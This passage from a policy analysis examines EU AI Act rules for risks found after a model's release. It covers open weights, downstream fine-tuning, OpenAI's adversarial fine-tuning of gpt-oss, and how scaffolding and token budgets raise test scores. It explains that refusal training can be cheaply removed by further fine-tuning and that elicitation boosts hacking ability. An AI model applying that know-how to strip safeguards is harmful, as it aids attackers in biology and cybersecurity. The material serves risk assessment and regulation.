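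Companies that release models quickly may rarely reach the six-month mark. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, less than 11 weeks after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Once a provider sells several better models, an older one may no longer count among its most capable, though many customers may still use it.

### What a late finding can still achieve

If customers use a model over the internet, the provider can respond within hours to a capability discovered after release. It can remove a tool, lower each customer's request limit, filter certain questions or restrict the riskiest functions to customers it has checked. If these measures aren't enough, it can withdraw the model. If it has kept logs, it can also search them for people who have already misused the capability. These steps can prevent further attacks, but they can't undo any that have already happened.

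A provider that has published a model's weights can do much less. It can stop offering the download, change the licence for new users, warn people and offer tools that help others reduce the risk, which the Code counts as a safeguard. But people who already have the weights can keep using them, remove the safeguards and pass on copies. The Code's security duties end when the weights become public, since there is nothing left to protect from theft. Post-market monitoring, as the Code defines it, also ends when the provider retires the model, even though copies of an open model may remain in use for years.

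A late finding can't be the main protection against a dangerous open model, but it is still useful. Software companies can use it to decide which flaws to fix first, and the provider can use it to decide what to test before publishing its next model.

A better approach is to learn from real use before publishing the weights. Samwald and colleagues suggest widening access in stages, including holding back the weights at first. A provider could sell access to a hosted model for six months, see what customers and outside evaluators discover, and then decide whether to publish. It would get much of the benefit of deciding later while it could still withdraw the model. Researchers and small companies that want to run or alter the model themselves would have to wait, and six months is a long time when models improve this quickly.

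### The record since August 2025

There is little public evidence about how well these rules have worked. Providers send their Model Reports to the AI Office and must publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. No published document appears to be titled "Model Report". Outsiders mostly rely on system cards, which companies were already publishing before the Code.

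Some of these look like the updates the Code requires. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* introduced GPT-5.2 and described its safety measures as largely the same as those for earlier models in the series. In October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* reported separate safety tests for updated versions of two existing models. The GPT-6.2 card has a public change log, which the Code also requires in an updated Model Report.

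Outsiders cannot use publication dates to check whether a provider assessed a change in time. For example, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to improve its responses to people in distress, and published its safety tests of the new version on 27 October in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The 24-day gap does not show that OpenAI broke the rule on deliberate changes, because OpenAI may have finished testing before the launch. A change meant to make the model safer would also not necessarily require an updated Model Report.

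*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, found that regulators face the same problem, with limited visibility into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to new findings about biological risk, both before and after release. It also found providers' evaluations hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and formats. It recommends, among other things, linking each capability threshold to a named response. That would especially help with findings made after release, because a provider that had already committed to suspending a function would find it harder to argue against the suspension once customers depended on that function.

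GovAI also points out that evaluations have focused on ordinary public releases and have covered trusted-access programmes less consistently. These programmes may give selected users abilities withheld from everyone else. Those users could be among the first to discover what a model can do, so weak monitoring there would be a serious gap.

A before-and-after comparison would show more clearly whether the Code has changed anything. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's third draft with commitments leading companies had already made. Repeating the comparison now would show which commitments are new, but not how well companies keep them.

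### Uncertainty, cost and blind spots

Companies can reasonably complain that a determination that is always open to revision leaves them unsure of their obligations. A hospital that builds a service on a hosted model also has to worry that the provider may restrict the model at short notice. Words like "materially" and "reasonable" are open to dispute, and parts of the Code still needed explaining more than a year after its release. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses how to interpret the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, and considers the measure that defines those responsibilities the most in need of clarification.

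Companies in other industries face similar uncertainty. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after American regulators approved it, when a long trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Few people concluded that regulators should stop reviewing medicines after approval. Uncertainty is a good reason to define the grounds for reassessment clearly, and perhaps to give customers notice when the danger is not urgent. The Code helps a little by requiring providers to list conditions in advance, though a provider that writes its own list can make it too narrow.

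The time assessment takes is a more serious problem for products that change constantly. A provider that updated its model every two weeks and spent 20 business days assessing each update would need 520 days of testing a year, about twice the number of working days available. It would have to run several assessments at once or release fewer updates. The Code avoids this by requiring a full assessment only for material changes and allowing providers to reuse earlier work that still applies. But the provider judges when these provisions apply, and it does so under commercial pressure.

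Some providers will also object to a duty to monitor what others build with their models. They cannot inspect every program that uses their model, and some of their customers are competitors who would not want them to. The Code doesn't require constant surveillance, and the deadline for reassessment starts only when the provider becomes aware of a problem. That could reward a company for not looking for problems, so monitoring has to be a separate duty. Independent evaluators and customer reports can catch some of what the provider misses. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also launched a public complaint tool and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

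Monitoring misses some of the most important uses, and this is the hardest objection to answer. A criminal who discovers that a model can break into banks will not report it. The provider may see only harmless-looking requests in its logs while the customer's own software combines the answers into an attack. If the model's weights are open, the provider may see nothing. A confirmed discovery is therefore much stronger evidence that a model has crossed a threshold than a lack of reports is that it has not. A provider should not remove safeguards because months have passed without reports, unless people with the skill and tools to find the ability have looked for it.

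### When a model falls behind

Later decisions can also reduce a provider's duties. The EU defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a model can stop meeting the definition without changing. The Code's chairs stressed this in a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. They had written the Safety and Security chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the systemic-risk rules. As more companies train models past 10^25 FLOP, a fixed compute threshold will cover many models well behind the frontier.

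If the Commission itself designated the model, the provider can request a reassessment after six months. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The Act provides no equally clear way to remove a model from the class if it was included because of its training compute. A provider can argue that its model does not belong there, but Article 52 describes this argument as part of the provider's first notification to the Commission. The 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP model in the worked example might be well behind the leading models two years later and still be above the threshold. The Commission could raise the threshold, but that would remove every model below the new number from the class, including any that were unusually dangerous for their size.

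A model also does not become harmless when newer models overtake it. If it could help a novice make a biological weapon in 2026, it can probably still do so in 2028, unless its provider has added safeguards or society has become better protected. For this kind of danger, a threshold tied to a fixed ability is a better basis for ending the provider's duties than a comparison with newer models.

A relative test is easier to justify when people can freely download a more capable model, because restricting the older one then prevents little. The Code already applies this reasoning to security, and does not require a provider to protect a model from theft if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model with public weights. But the Code does not specify whether the model must be inferior in every respect. A model that is worse at most tasks may still be better at designing viruses,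 so before relaxing security, a provider should compare the two models on the abilities that made the older one dangerous.

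## Fine-tuning after release, by the developer and by others

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, so a comparison of what two models can do today may not hold later. The EU guidelines count a developer's own later training towards the model's total training compute, but when an outsider fine-tunes a downloaded copy, it might be that no one counts the added compute or tests the modified model.

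### New abilities and removed refusals

Fine-tuning can make a released model more dangerous by teaching it to do something better, or by stopping it from refusing to do something it could already do.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes how it responds but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in the weights. An outsider can undo the refusals with further training that rewards the model for answering. This takes fairly little compute because the training only has to change which answer the model gives, not teach it anything new.

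Adding an ability is harder. The model needs good examples, or tasks whose results someone can check, and usually a lot of practice. It tends to improve most in the subject it is trained on. If it fails every attempt, reinforcement learning has no success to reward.

Fine-tuning that only removes refusals doesn't take a model across a capability threshold. If the version without refusals is above the threshold, the original was too, and a developer that tested only the version with refusals failed to detect it. But if an outsider's fine-tuning adds a new ability, the developer may have been right that the model it released was below the threshold.

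Refusals can also weaken by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can erode a model's safety training. A company that adapts a model to its own paperwork could end up with one that refuses less.

### Early estimates of gains and costs

It is hard to compare a gain of 10 points on a maths test with 10 points on a test of general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the new technique:

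compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the original model, and C′ is the compute needed to train, without the technique, a model that performs as well as the improved one. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 50% on a test, and fine-tuning raises its score to 60%. If a model without the fine-tuning would need 5 × 10^24 FLOP to score 60%, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to published results for fine-tuning and other techniques, such as better prompting. The results match the figures that Heim and Koessler cite: most techniques had a gain above 5, some were above 20, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training compute. Four of the examples that involved fine-tuning were:

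| Model | What it learned from | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost, as a share of original training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Using a web browser to answer questions | Over 13 on one test | About 0.01% |
| Toolformer | Using a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on several tests | About 0.1% |
| Orca | Detailed explanations written by larger models | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% |
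| Minerva | Scientific papers with their formulas kept intact | About 5 on easier tests, over 67 on harder maths | About 10% |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any one of these estimates, though they thought the estimates were informative as a group. One extrapolation method gave Minerva a gain of 1.2 million on a maths test when voting among its answers was also used, and they acknowledged that some of these results seemed implausible. A gain of 20 on one test does not make a model as useful overall as one trained with 20 times the compute. Orca's method cannot improve the largest models, because it needs a better model to learn from.

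The estimates are also old, and many compare a fine-tuned model with one that had received little training after pre-training. Developers now do a lot of that training before release, so an outsider starts with a model that already has many of the easy gains. Someone who downloads a model in 2026 may therefore not be able to get another 5-fold gain for 1% of the cost.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

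Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested how much capability an outsider could add by fine-tuning. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not have trained such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned a nearly final version of the model with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

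They first trained the model further until it refused almost no unsafe requests, while maintaining its scores on general tests. They then trained it on biology problems with access to a web browser, and separately on 264 hacking exercises, keeping a set of professional-level exercises for the final test.

The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On written questions about each stage of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the approximate expert score of 20%. But the fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High level, on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower than o3 on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3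 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing.

After cybersecurity training, scores on the professional exercises rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and no version could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. Wallace and colleagues explain that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, and browsing rarely helped with them. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and it had already been trained extensively to work as an agent.

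OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI then published the weights.

This result is much better evidence than a test of the released version alone, because skilled people tried hard to make the model dangerous. It also supports the distinction between exposing an ability and adding one, since most of the apparent gain in biology was not new knowledge. Still, the company was judging a model it wanted to release, though it got feedback from outside groups, including METR.

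The attack was also limited by fairly small training sets and simple software around the model. Wallace and colleagues did not try further pre-training on the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. They found that o4-mini, another OpenAI model, performed about the same on biology tests despite having about twice as much biology-related data in pre-training. This suggests that an attacker would not gain much quickly by putting the data back, but it does not test that directly.

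### Biology tests since gpt-oss

Some open-weight models are trained on biological data instead of ordinary text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) considers attackers who want to use such models to design dangerous viruses, and assumes that anyone with the weights can fine-tune the models on public biological data. A developer therefore can't rely on leaving dangerous material out of the training set if an outsider can download the same material and fine-tune the model on it.

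For a more recent open-weight release, Reflection relied partly on a small trial with people. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes testing whether an unreleased version of its Beam model helped novices more than Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, to develop a plan for reconstructing a virus that could serve as a weapon. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, though it acknowledged the small sample and a significant outlier. This conclusion seems too strong, since even the trial with 153 novices described earlier was too small to rule out a moderate effect. A trial with novices also reveals little about what a skilled group could add through further training.

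A high test score after fine-tuning can also exaggerate the danger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that benchmark results do not show that a model can support a real experiment from start to finish. A low score is more informative, because a fine-tuned model that fails written tests probably lacks skills an attacker would need.

### When an outsider becomes a provider

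In EU guidance, an outsider who changes a model is called a downstream modifier. Under the AI Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when the modifier takes on a provider's duties. Under section 3.2 of the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

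If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used, the compute threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) when the original is a systemic-risk model. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22), because the Commission uses 10^23 as a rough lower limit for calling a model general-purpose.

The Commission expects that much training to change a model significantly and to involve a lot of new data, which authorities and other companies may need to know about. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission also believes that its provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would affect that risk. The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed number because training a large model on the same amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one.

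Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model enough to pass the threshold must notify the European Commission and take on the extra duties. The Commission says this happens "only in exceptional circumstances" and wants most developers to be able to build on existing models without excessive burden. It acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the threshold.

None of the fine-tuning in Davidson and colleagues' review would have qualified, because even Minerva's used only about 10% of the original compute, not a third. The attacker that OpenAI imagined would also fall short if the target were a 3 × 10^25 FLOP model, for which a third is 10^25. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 running at half its peak speed, $1 million buys about 9 × 10^23 FLOP and $10 million about 9 × 10^24. The rule reasonably spares ordinary businesses from paperwork, but it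 does not identify the people most likely to make a model dangerous.

### Two modified models

Two examples show how the rule could work in practice. The answers are a reading of the guidelines, not settled law.

| | Small addition to a large model | Large addition to a smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Original training compute | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Outsider's fine-tuning | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
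| Share of the original | 0.1% | 22% |
| Line for becoming a provider | 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Line if the original compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

Suppose the small addition teaches the large model to break into well-defended networks. At the price assumed above, the training would cost about $34,000. The outsider would have to use more than 300 times as much compute to count as a provider, so under the compute test it has no duty to notify anyone.

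The outsider could still count as a provider, because the figure of a third is only an indication and a new ability to attack networks looks like a significant change in systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that compute is not the only criterion that could make a modifier a provider. But under the guidelines only compute can trigger notification, so an outsider that counts as a provider because of the model's new ability may not have to notify.

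The original provider should already have notified the Commission, because its model was above 10^25 FLOP from the start, and it has to keep assessing the model's risks. The guidelines don't cover smaller modifications. Orrick takes this to mean that the original provider remains responsible, except possibly when the outsider markets the new version under its own name. The Commission's reasoning supports this reading, because if the provider can't foresee large modifications but can foresee small ones, it should presumably plan for the small ones.

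If the provider has signed the Code of Practice and learns about the new skill, it would probably have to reassess the model. Otherwise, nobody has to. Orrick points out that the Act does not require modifiers to inform the original provider, and suggests that providers require this by contract. Some open-source providers could lose their exemptions from parts of the Act by adding such terms, but the provider in this example would not, because those exemptions don't cover systemic-risk models. The terms would help the provider learn about changes made by honest customers, but not those made by criminals.

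The answer could change if the outsider used a fine-tuning service run by the original provider. The Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who modified a model. If the provider kept the weights on its own computers, it might count as the modifier and have to assess the new version as its own.

The large addition, the outsider's 2 × 10^24 FLOP, brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, past the threshold for systemic risk. If the original provider had done the same training, it would have had to notify the Commission. But the outsider used less than a third of the original compute, so under the guidelines it is not a provider. The original provider doesn't have to count the outsider's compute either, because it neither did the training nor had someone do it on its behalf. So probably nobody has to notify the Commission or carry out the assessments required for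 a systemic-risk model.

A court could disagree. The Act's presumption applies to the compute used to train a model, whoever paid for it. In Annex A.1, the European Commission also says that a developer who builds a model from existing weights should count the compute used to produce them. On that view, the outsider has developed a new model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and must notify if it puts the model on the EU market under its own name. This reading of the Act is defensible, but it would make the one-third rule pointless for many models just under 10^25.

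The result is even odder if the outsider does not know how much compute went into the original model. It may be unable to estimate this, because published weights show the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens. The threshold for becoming a provider then drops from 3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the outsider's fine-tuning used about 60 times that amount. The outsider therefore becomes a provider because it does not know the original compute, and for the same reason it cannot work out that the total has passed 10^25. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can thus give its customers more duties while making those duties harder to understand.

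Orrick notes that the guidelines do not specify whether a modifier's successive changes are counted together, and recommends keeping a running total. Two rounds of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would together equal 44% of the smaller model's original compute, though neither round would cross the line on its own.

### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

A regulator could look at how a model has changed instead of how much compute was used to change it. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) explores this idea. It is an outside study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and is part of a collection that the Centre says informed the Commission's guidelines (Joint Research Centre, 2025).

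They propose two measures. The one they prefer compares broad capability profiles. Testers estimate a model's level in each of four areas of cognitive ability before and after the change, then add up the differences:

d = |change in area 1| + |change in area 2| + |change in area 3| + |change in area 4|

If general training raises a model's score by 0.3 in every area, d is 1.2. If narrower training raises its score by 0.3 in only one area, d is 0.3. A regulator that set the limit at 1 would treat only the broadly trained version as a new model.

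The other measure compares the two versions' answers to individual questions and adjusts for agreement that would happen by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 1 means that the versions always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than two independent models would. If observed agreement is 0.85 and expected agreement is 0.6, the score is about 0.63. The score depends heavily on the questions, so a tester can look for changes in a particular subject by choosing questions about it.

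Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth. That makes sense for deciding whether a model is new. A profile would probably work better than the compute rule for the large addition described above, as 22% more training could improve the model in many areas. But it could easily miss the hacking skill from the small addition, since they acknowledge that profiles are unsuitable for detecting improvement at a few specific tasks. A set of hacking questions might catch it. They leave open where any limit should be, and do not try to determine when a modification gives a model systemic risk.

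They also doubt that compute predicts changes in behaviour well without evidence for each method of fine-tuning. Some methods achieve a similar effect with much less compute than others, and adding skills or knowledge is much harder than removing them. They suggest varying the amount of training across several models, measuring how much each model changes, and setting a compute limit only if compute proves a good predictor. The Commission cites no such experiments in explaining the figure of a third.

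One clear advantage of the compute rule is that a modifier can apply it before training begins. A modifier can measure behaviour only after training, and needs the skill and money to test both the original and modified models. That would be a heavy burden for a small company adapting a chatbot for customer service. A sensible compromise would be to keep the compute rule for general duties and add a short test in dangerous subjects for anyone who deliberately trains a model in them, such as a security firm that teaches a model to find software flaws.

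### Testing the worst case before publishing weights

Rules for modifiers will not stop someone who fine-tunes a model in secret to commit a crime. Tse and colleagues point out that the provider can also no longer monitor how people use the model once the weights are public. Its last effective decision is whether to publish the weights, so that decision has to account for what others could turn the model into.

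OpenAI adopted this standard for gpt-oss, reasoning that a rigorous assessment must cover the ways an attacker could feasibly modify a model. Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, also consider worst-case fine-tuning tests necessary before release. They want developers to set the test results that trigger action more conservatively for open models, because developers have fewer ways to limit the harm later. Suppose a threshold is a score of 50% on a hacking test. A model that scores 30% before further fine-tuning but 55% after a serious attempt at it should count as above the threshold if its developer plans to publish the weights.

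One objection to such tests is their cost. A university or small company may not have a seven-figure budget or a team that can do what OpenAI did, which is a good reason not to demand the tests for every open model. The objection is less convincing for the most capable models, whose developers have already paid for a very large training run. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models at or near the frontier for similar reasons.

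The largest models are also expensive to run and fine-tune, so few attackers could afford to modify them. Tse and colleagues accept that the danger therefore comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But one such group is enough, because it can share the modified weights with others who could not have produced them. The recipients would still need computing power to run the model, which is much cheaper to rent than the power to train it.

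A worst-case test also measures only potential harm, not the benefits of open weights. With open weights, researchers can study a model directly, hospitals can keep sensitive data on their own computers, and security teams can adapt a model to defend their networks. Tse and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report 2026 for the view that such benefits may outweigh the added risk. That could justify releasing the weights despite a worrying result, but developers still need the test to know how large a risk they are weighing against the benefits.

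Some developers compare a new model with models people can already download. The Code's security duties are relaxed on the basis of a similar comparison. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases, and Reflection made one for Beam. The comparison can be hard to make fairly. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

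Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single release is a clear jump. If the best open model scores 40 on a test, the threshold is 60 and each new release adds 3 points, the seventh release crosses the threshold. Every developer in the series could truthfully claim to have added very little. Comparing a model with existing ones therefore helps show the effect of one release, but a developer also needs a fixed threshold.

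The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can test the true worst case. A developer can measure only what its own staff can achieve with the methods and data they have at the time. Wallace and colleagues listed several things they had not tried, and outsiders have now had more than a year to try them. The weights of gpt-oss are still public, so anyone can apply a training method invented in 2026 to a model OpenAI cleared in 2025.

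## Scaffolding, inference compute and better elicitation

A released model can also cross a capability threshold without any change to its weights. Users can connect it to tools, let it work for longer, write better prompts or have it attempt a task many times. None of this adds to the training compute on which the EU and the American states base their compute thresholds. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP still counts as a 9 × 10^24 FLOP model, however much computing power people use to run it. A customer who reaches the model over the internet can do most of these things without the weights, for the price of using it.

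### How the same weights produce better results

A language model on its own only produces text. The simplest useful scaffold runs any command the model writes, returns the output and prompts it for the next command. Researchers call this loop ReAct. The model can then read an error message and fix its mistake, whereas without tools it has to get everything right the first time.

Long tasks also require memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold eventually has to discard earlier work or replace it with a summary, which is called compaction. If it discards the wrong part, the model may repeat work.

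More elaborate scaffolds add planning. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes one called Triframe, in which one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions and several more compare the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action.

A user can also just make more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

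1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. That assumption is generous, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will probably fail every time. The user also has to recognise the attempt that worked. This is easy for someone breaking into a network, who can see whether they got in. But a novice with 50 laboratory plans, a few of them sound, may not know which to follow.

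### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two setups. The standard setup is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses features OpenAI built for its own models. These features preserve a model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarise long conversations.

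Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's later results for GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose a rule imposed extra duties on any model that scored at least 80%:

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, below the threshold | 99.9%, above it |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, below the threshold | 100%, above it |

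The rule would give opposite determinations for each model, both based on accurate measurements. Skill at puzzle games is harmless, but a hacking test could produce the same disagreement.

ARC Prize publishes both scores because the standard setup compares models on equal terms, while the adapted one measures how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it. A safety determination should rely mainly on the adapted setup, since an attacker has no reason to handicap the model. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the company's models already use such features in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, where they keep their reasoning and summarise long conversations. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly on the games partly because the test software discarded its reasoning and dropped the older part of the conversation.

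GPT-6 Astra's best run also cost less in the adapted setup, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 in the standard one. Scores in the standard setup ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, while scores in the adapted setup never fell below 96%. A tester who used the standard setup with a low reasoning level would have greatly underestimated what Astra could do.

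OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the 99.9% score. A company has much more reason to find the best setup for a test when a high score is good publicity than when it would bring extra duties.

Outsiders can find a better setup too. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents describes running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with its own open-source software, and compares the result with the model's existing score of about 30%. Strands Agents was promoting its product, so the comparison deserves some caution, but the reported gain required no change by Anthropic.

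### Larger budgets for hacking tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has studied how test results change with inference compute. Testers usually measure this compute in tokens, counting the text a model reads and writes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity.

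McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended this work to seven benchmarks and up to 12 models. They raised the usual token limits, summarised earlier work when a conversation grew too long, and let models submit answers repeatedly. They kept the methods simple to find out what anyone could achieve without designing software for each test.

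One benchmark consisted of 71 hacking exercises in which a model proves it succeeded by finding a hidden piece of text. All ten models tested on it were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

AISI also estimated time horizons for hacking tasks, using an 80% success rate where METR uses 50%. For the best models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon from roughly two hours to 14. A company with a threshold at eight hours would therefore have to set a token budget before it could decide whether its model had crossed the threshold.

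A small token budget makes test results least reliable for long tasks, which tend to be the ones that matter for severe harm. AISI found that a task a person could finish in a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, while an hour-long task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. In one of its tests, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with less than 30 million tokens. If testers had stopped at 10 million, every model would have failed, including those that could finish with more.

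Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in hacking ability is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer that judges a new model by comparing it with the last one may therefore see a modest improvement if it tests both with the same small budget, when a larger budget would show a big one.

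### Where extra compute helps less

The gains vary a lot by subject. McFadyen and colleagues compared the upper end of the usual budget for each of five benchmarks with their own larger budget:

| Subject and benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget in tokens | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert mathematics (FrontierMath) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
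| Computer tasks (TerminalBench) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| Programming (SWE-Bench Pro) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Medicine (HealthBench) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains for programming and computer tasks are small partly because testers already use large budgets for them. In the medical test, by contrast, the budget grew more than 600-fold with almost no effect. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. Determinations about biology might therefore depend less on the token budget than those about hacking. But a test of medical conversations is weak evidence about laboratory planning, and the mathematics result rests on only 12 problems.

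On the academic questions, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told after each one whether it was correct, but only 9.3 when it wasn't told. The scoring also gave credit if any submission was correct, even if the model later submitted a different answer. Someone attacking a network gets that kind of feedback and can stop at the first success, so the method suits hacking tests. It probably overstates a model's ability in subjects where the user can't check the answers.

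Many attackers can afford large token budgets. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, 50 million tokens cost $250. A developer that ran all 71 hacking exercises five times each, using the full budget every time, would pay about $89,000. That is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so expense is a weak reason to stop testing early. As prices fall after release, more people can afford the larger budgets, even if nobody discovers anything new about the model.

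### Better software does not always help

METR found much less room for improvement on its software tasks. Its default scaffolds are fairly simple, and some people suspected that they understated what models could do, so METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and GPT-5 with OpenAI's Codex. Neither combination did significantly better than METR's default scaffolds.

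METR calculated each model's time horizon on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of these comparisons, about what chance would give, and Codex in only 14.5%. When METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens with Claude Code, the preliminary estimate of its time horizon barely changed.

This evidence has some limits. People normally use these products interactively and check in on the work, but METR ran its tests with no user present. GPT-5 ended many runs by offering further help, as if a user were there. METR also thought that small changes to the prompts might have moderately improved the results.

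Earlier tests suggested a larger effect. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, cites METR's 2024 finding that elicitation mattered much more than model version on certain agent tasks. Developers have since trained models heavily to work as agents, which may have made them less dependent on scaffolding.

A plausible way to reconcile METR's result with the ARC-AGI-3 scores is that a model performs much worse when it lacks something basic, such as memory, a necessary tool or enough tokens, but refining the setup further adds little once it has all of these. If so, a developer can avoid many bad surprises by checking that its testers gave the model everything an ordinary customer would have.

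### ChatGPT agent and biology

In April 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group determined that the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did not reach the High level in biology or any other category the company tracked. Two months later, OpenAI executives told Axios that they expected some of o3's successors to reach that level (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025).

On 17 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could research a question across many websites, operate a browser and run programs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) announced that, as a precaution, the company would treat the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry and turn on the matching safeguards. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its definition of High.

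Tools only partly explain the crossing, because OpenAI's agent ran on a new model in the same family as o3, so both the weights and the tools had changed. OpenAI also gave a different reason for its decision. Its earlier models had already been close to High, and it believed that a series of small improvements could add up to a crossing.

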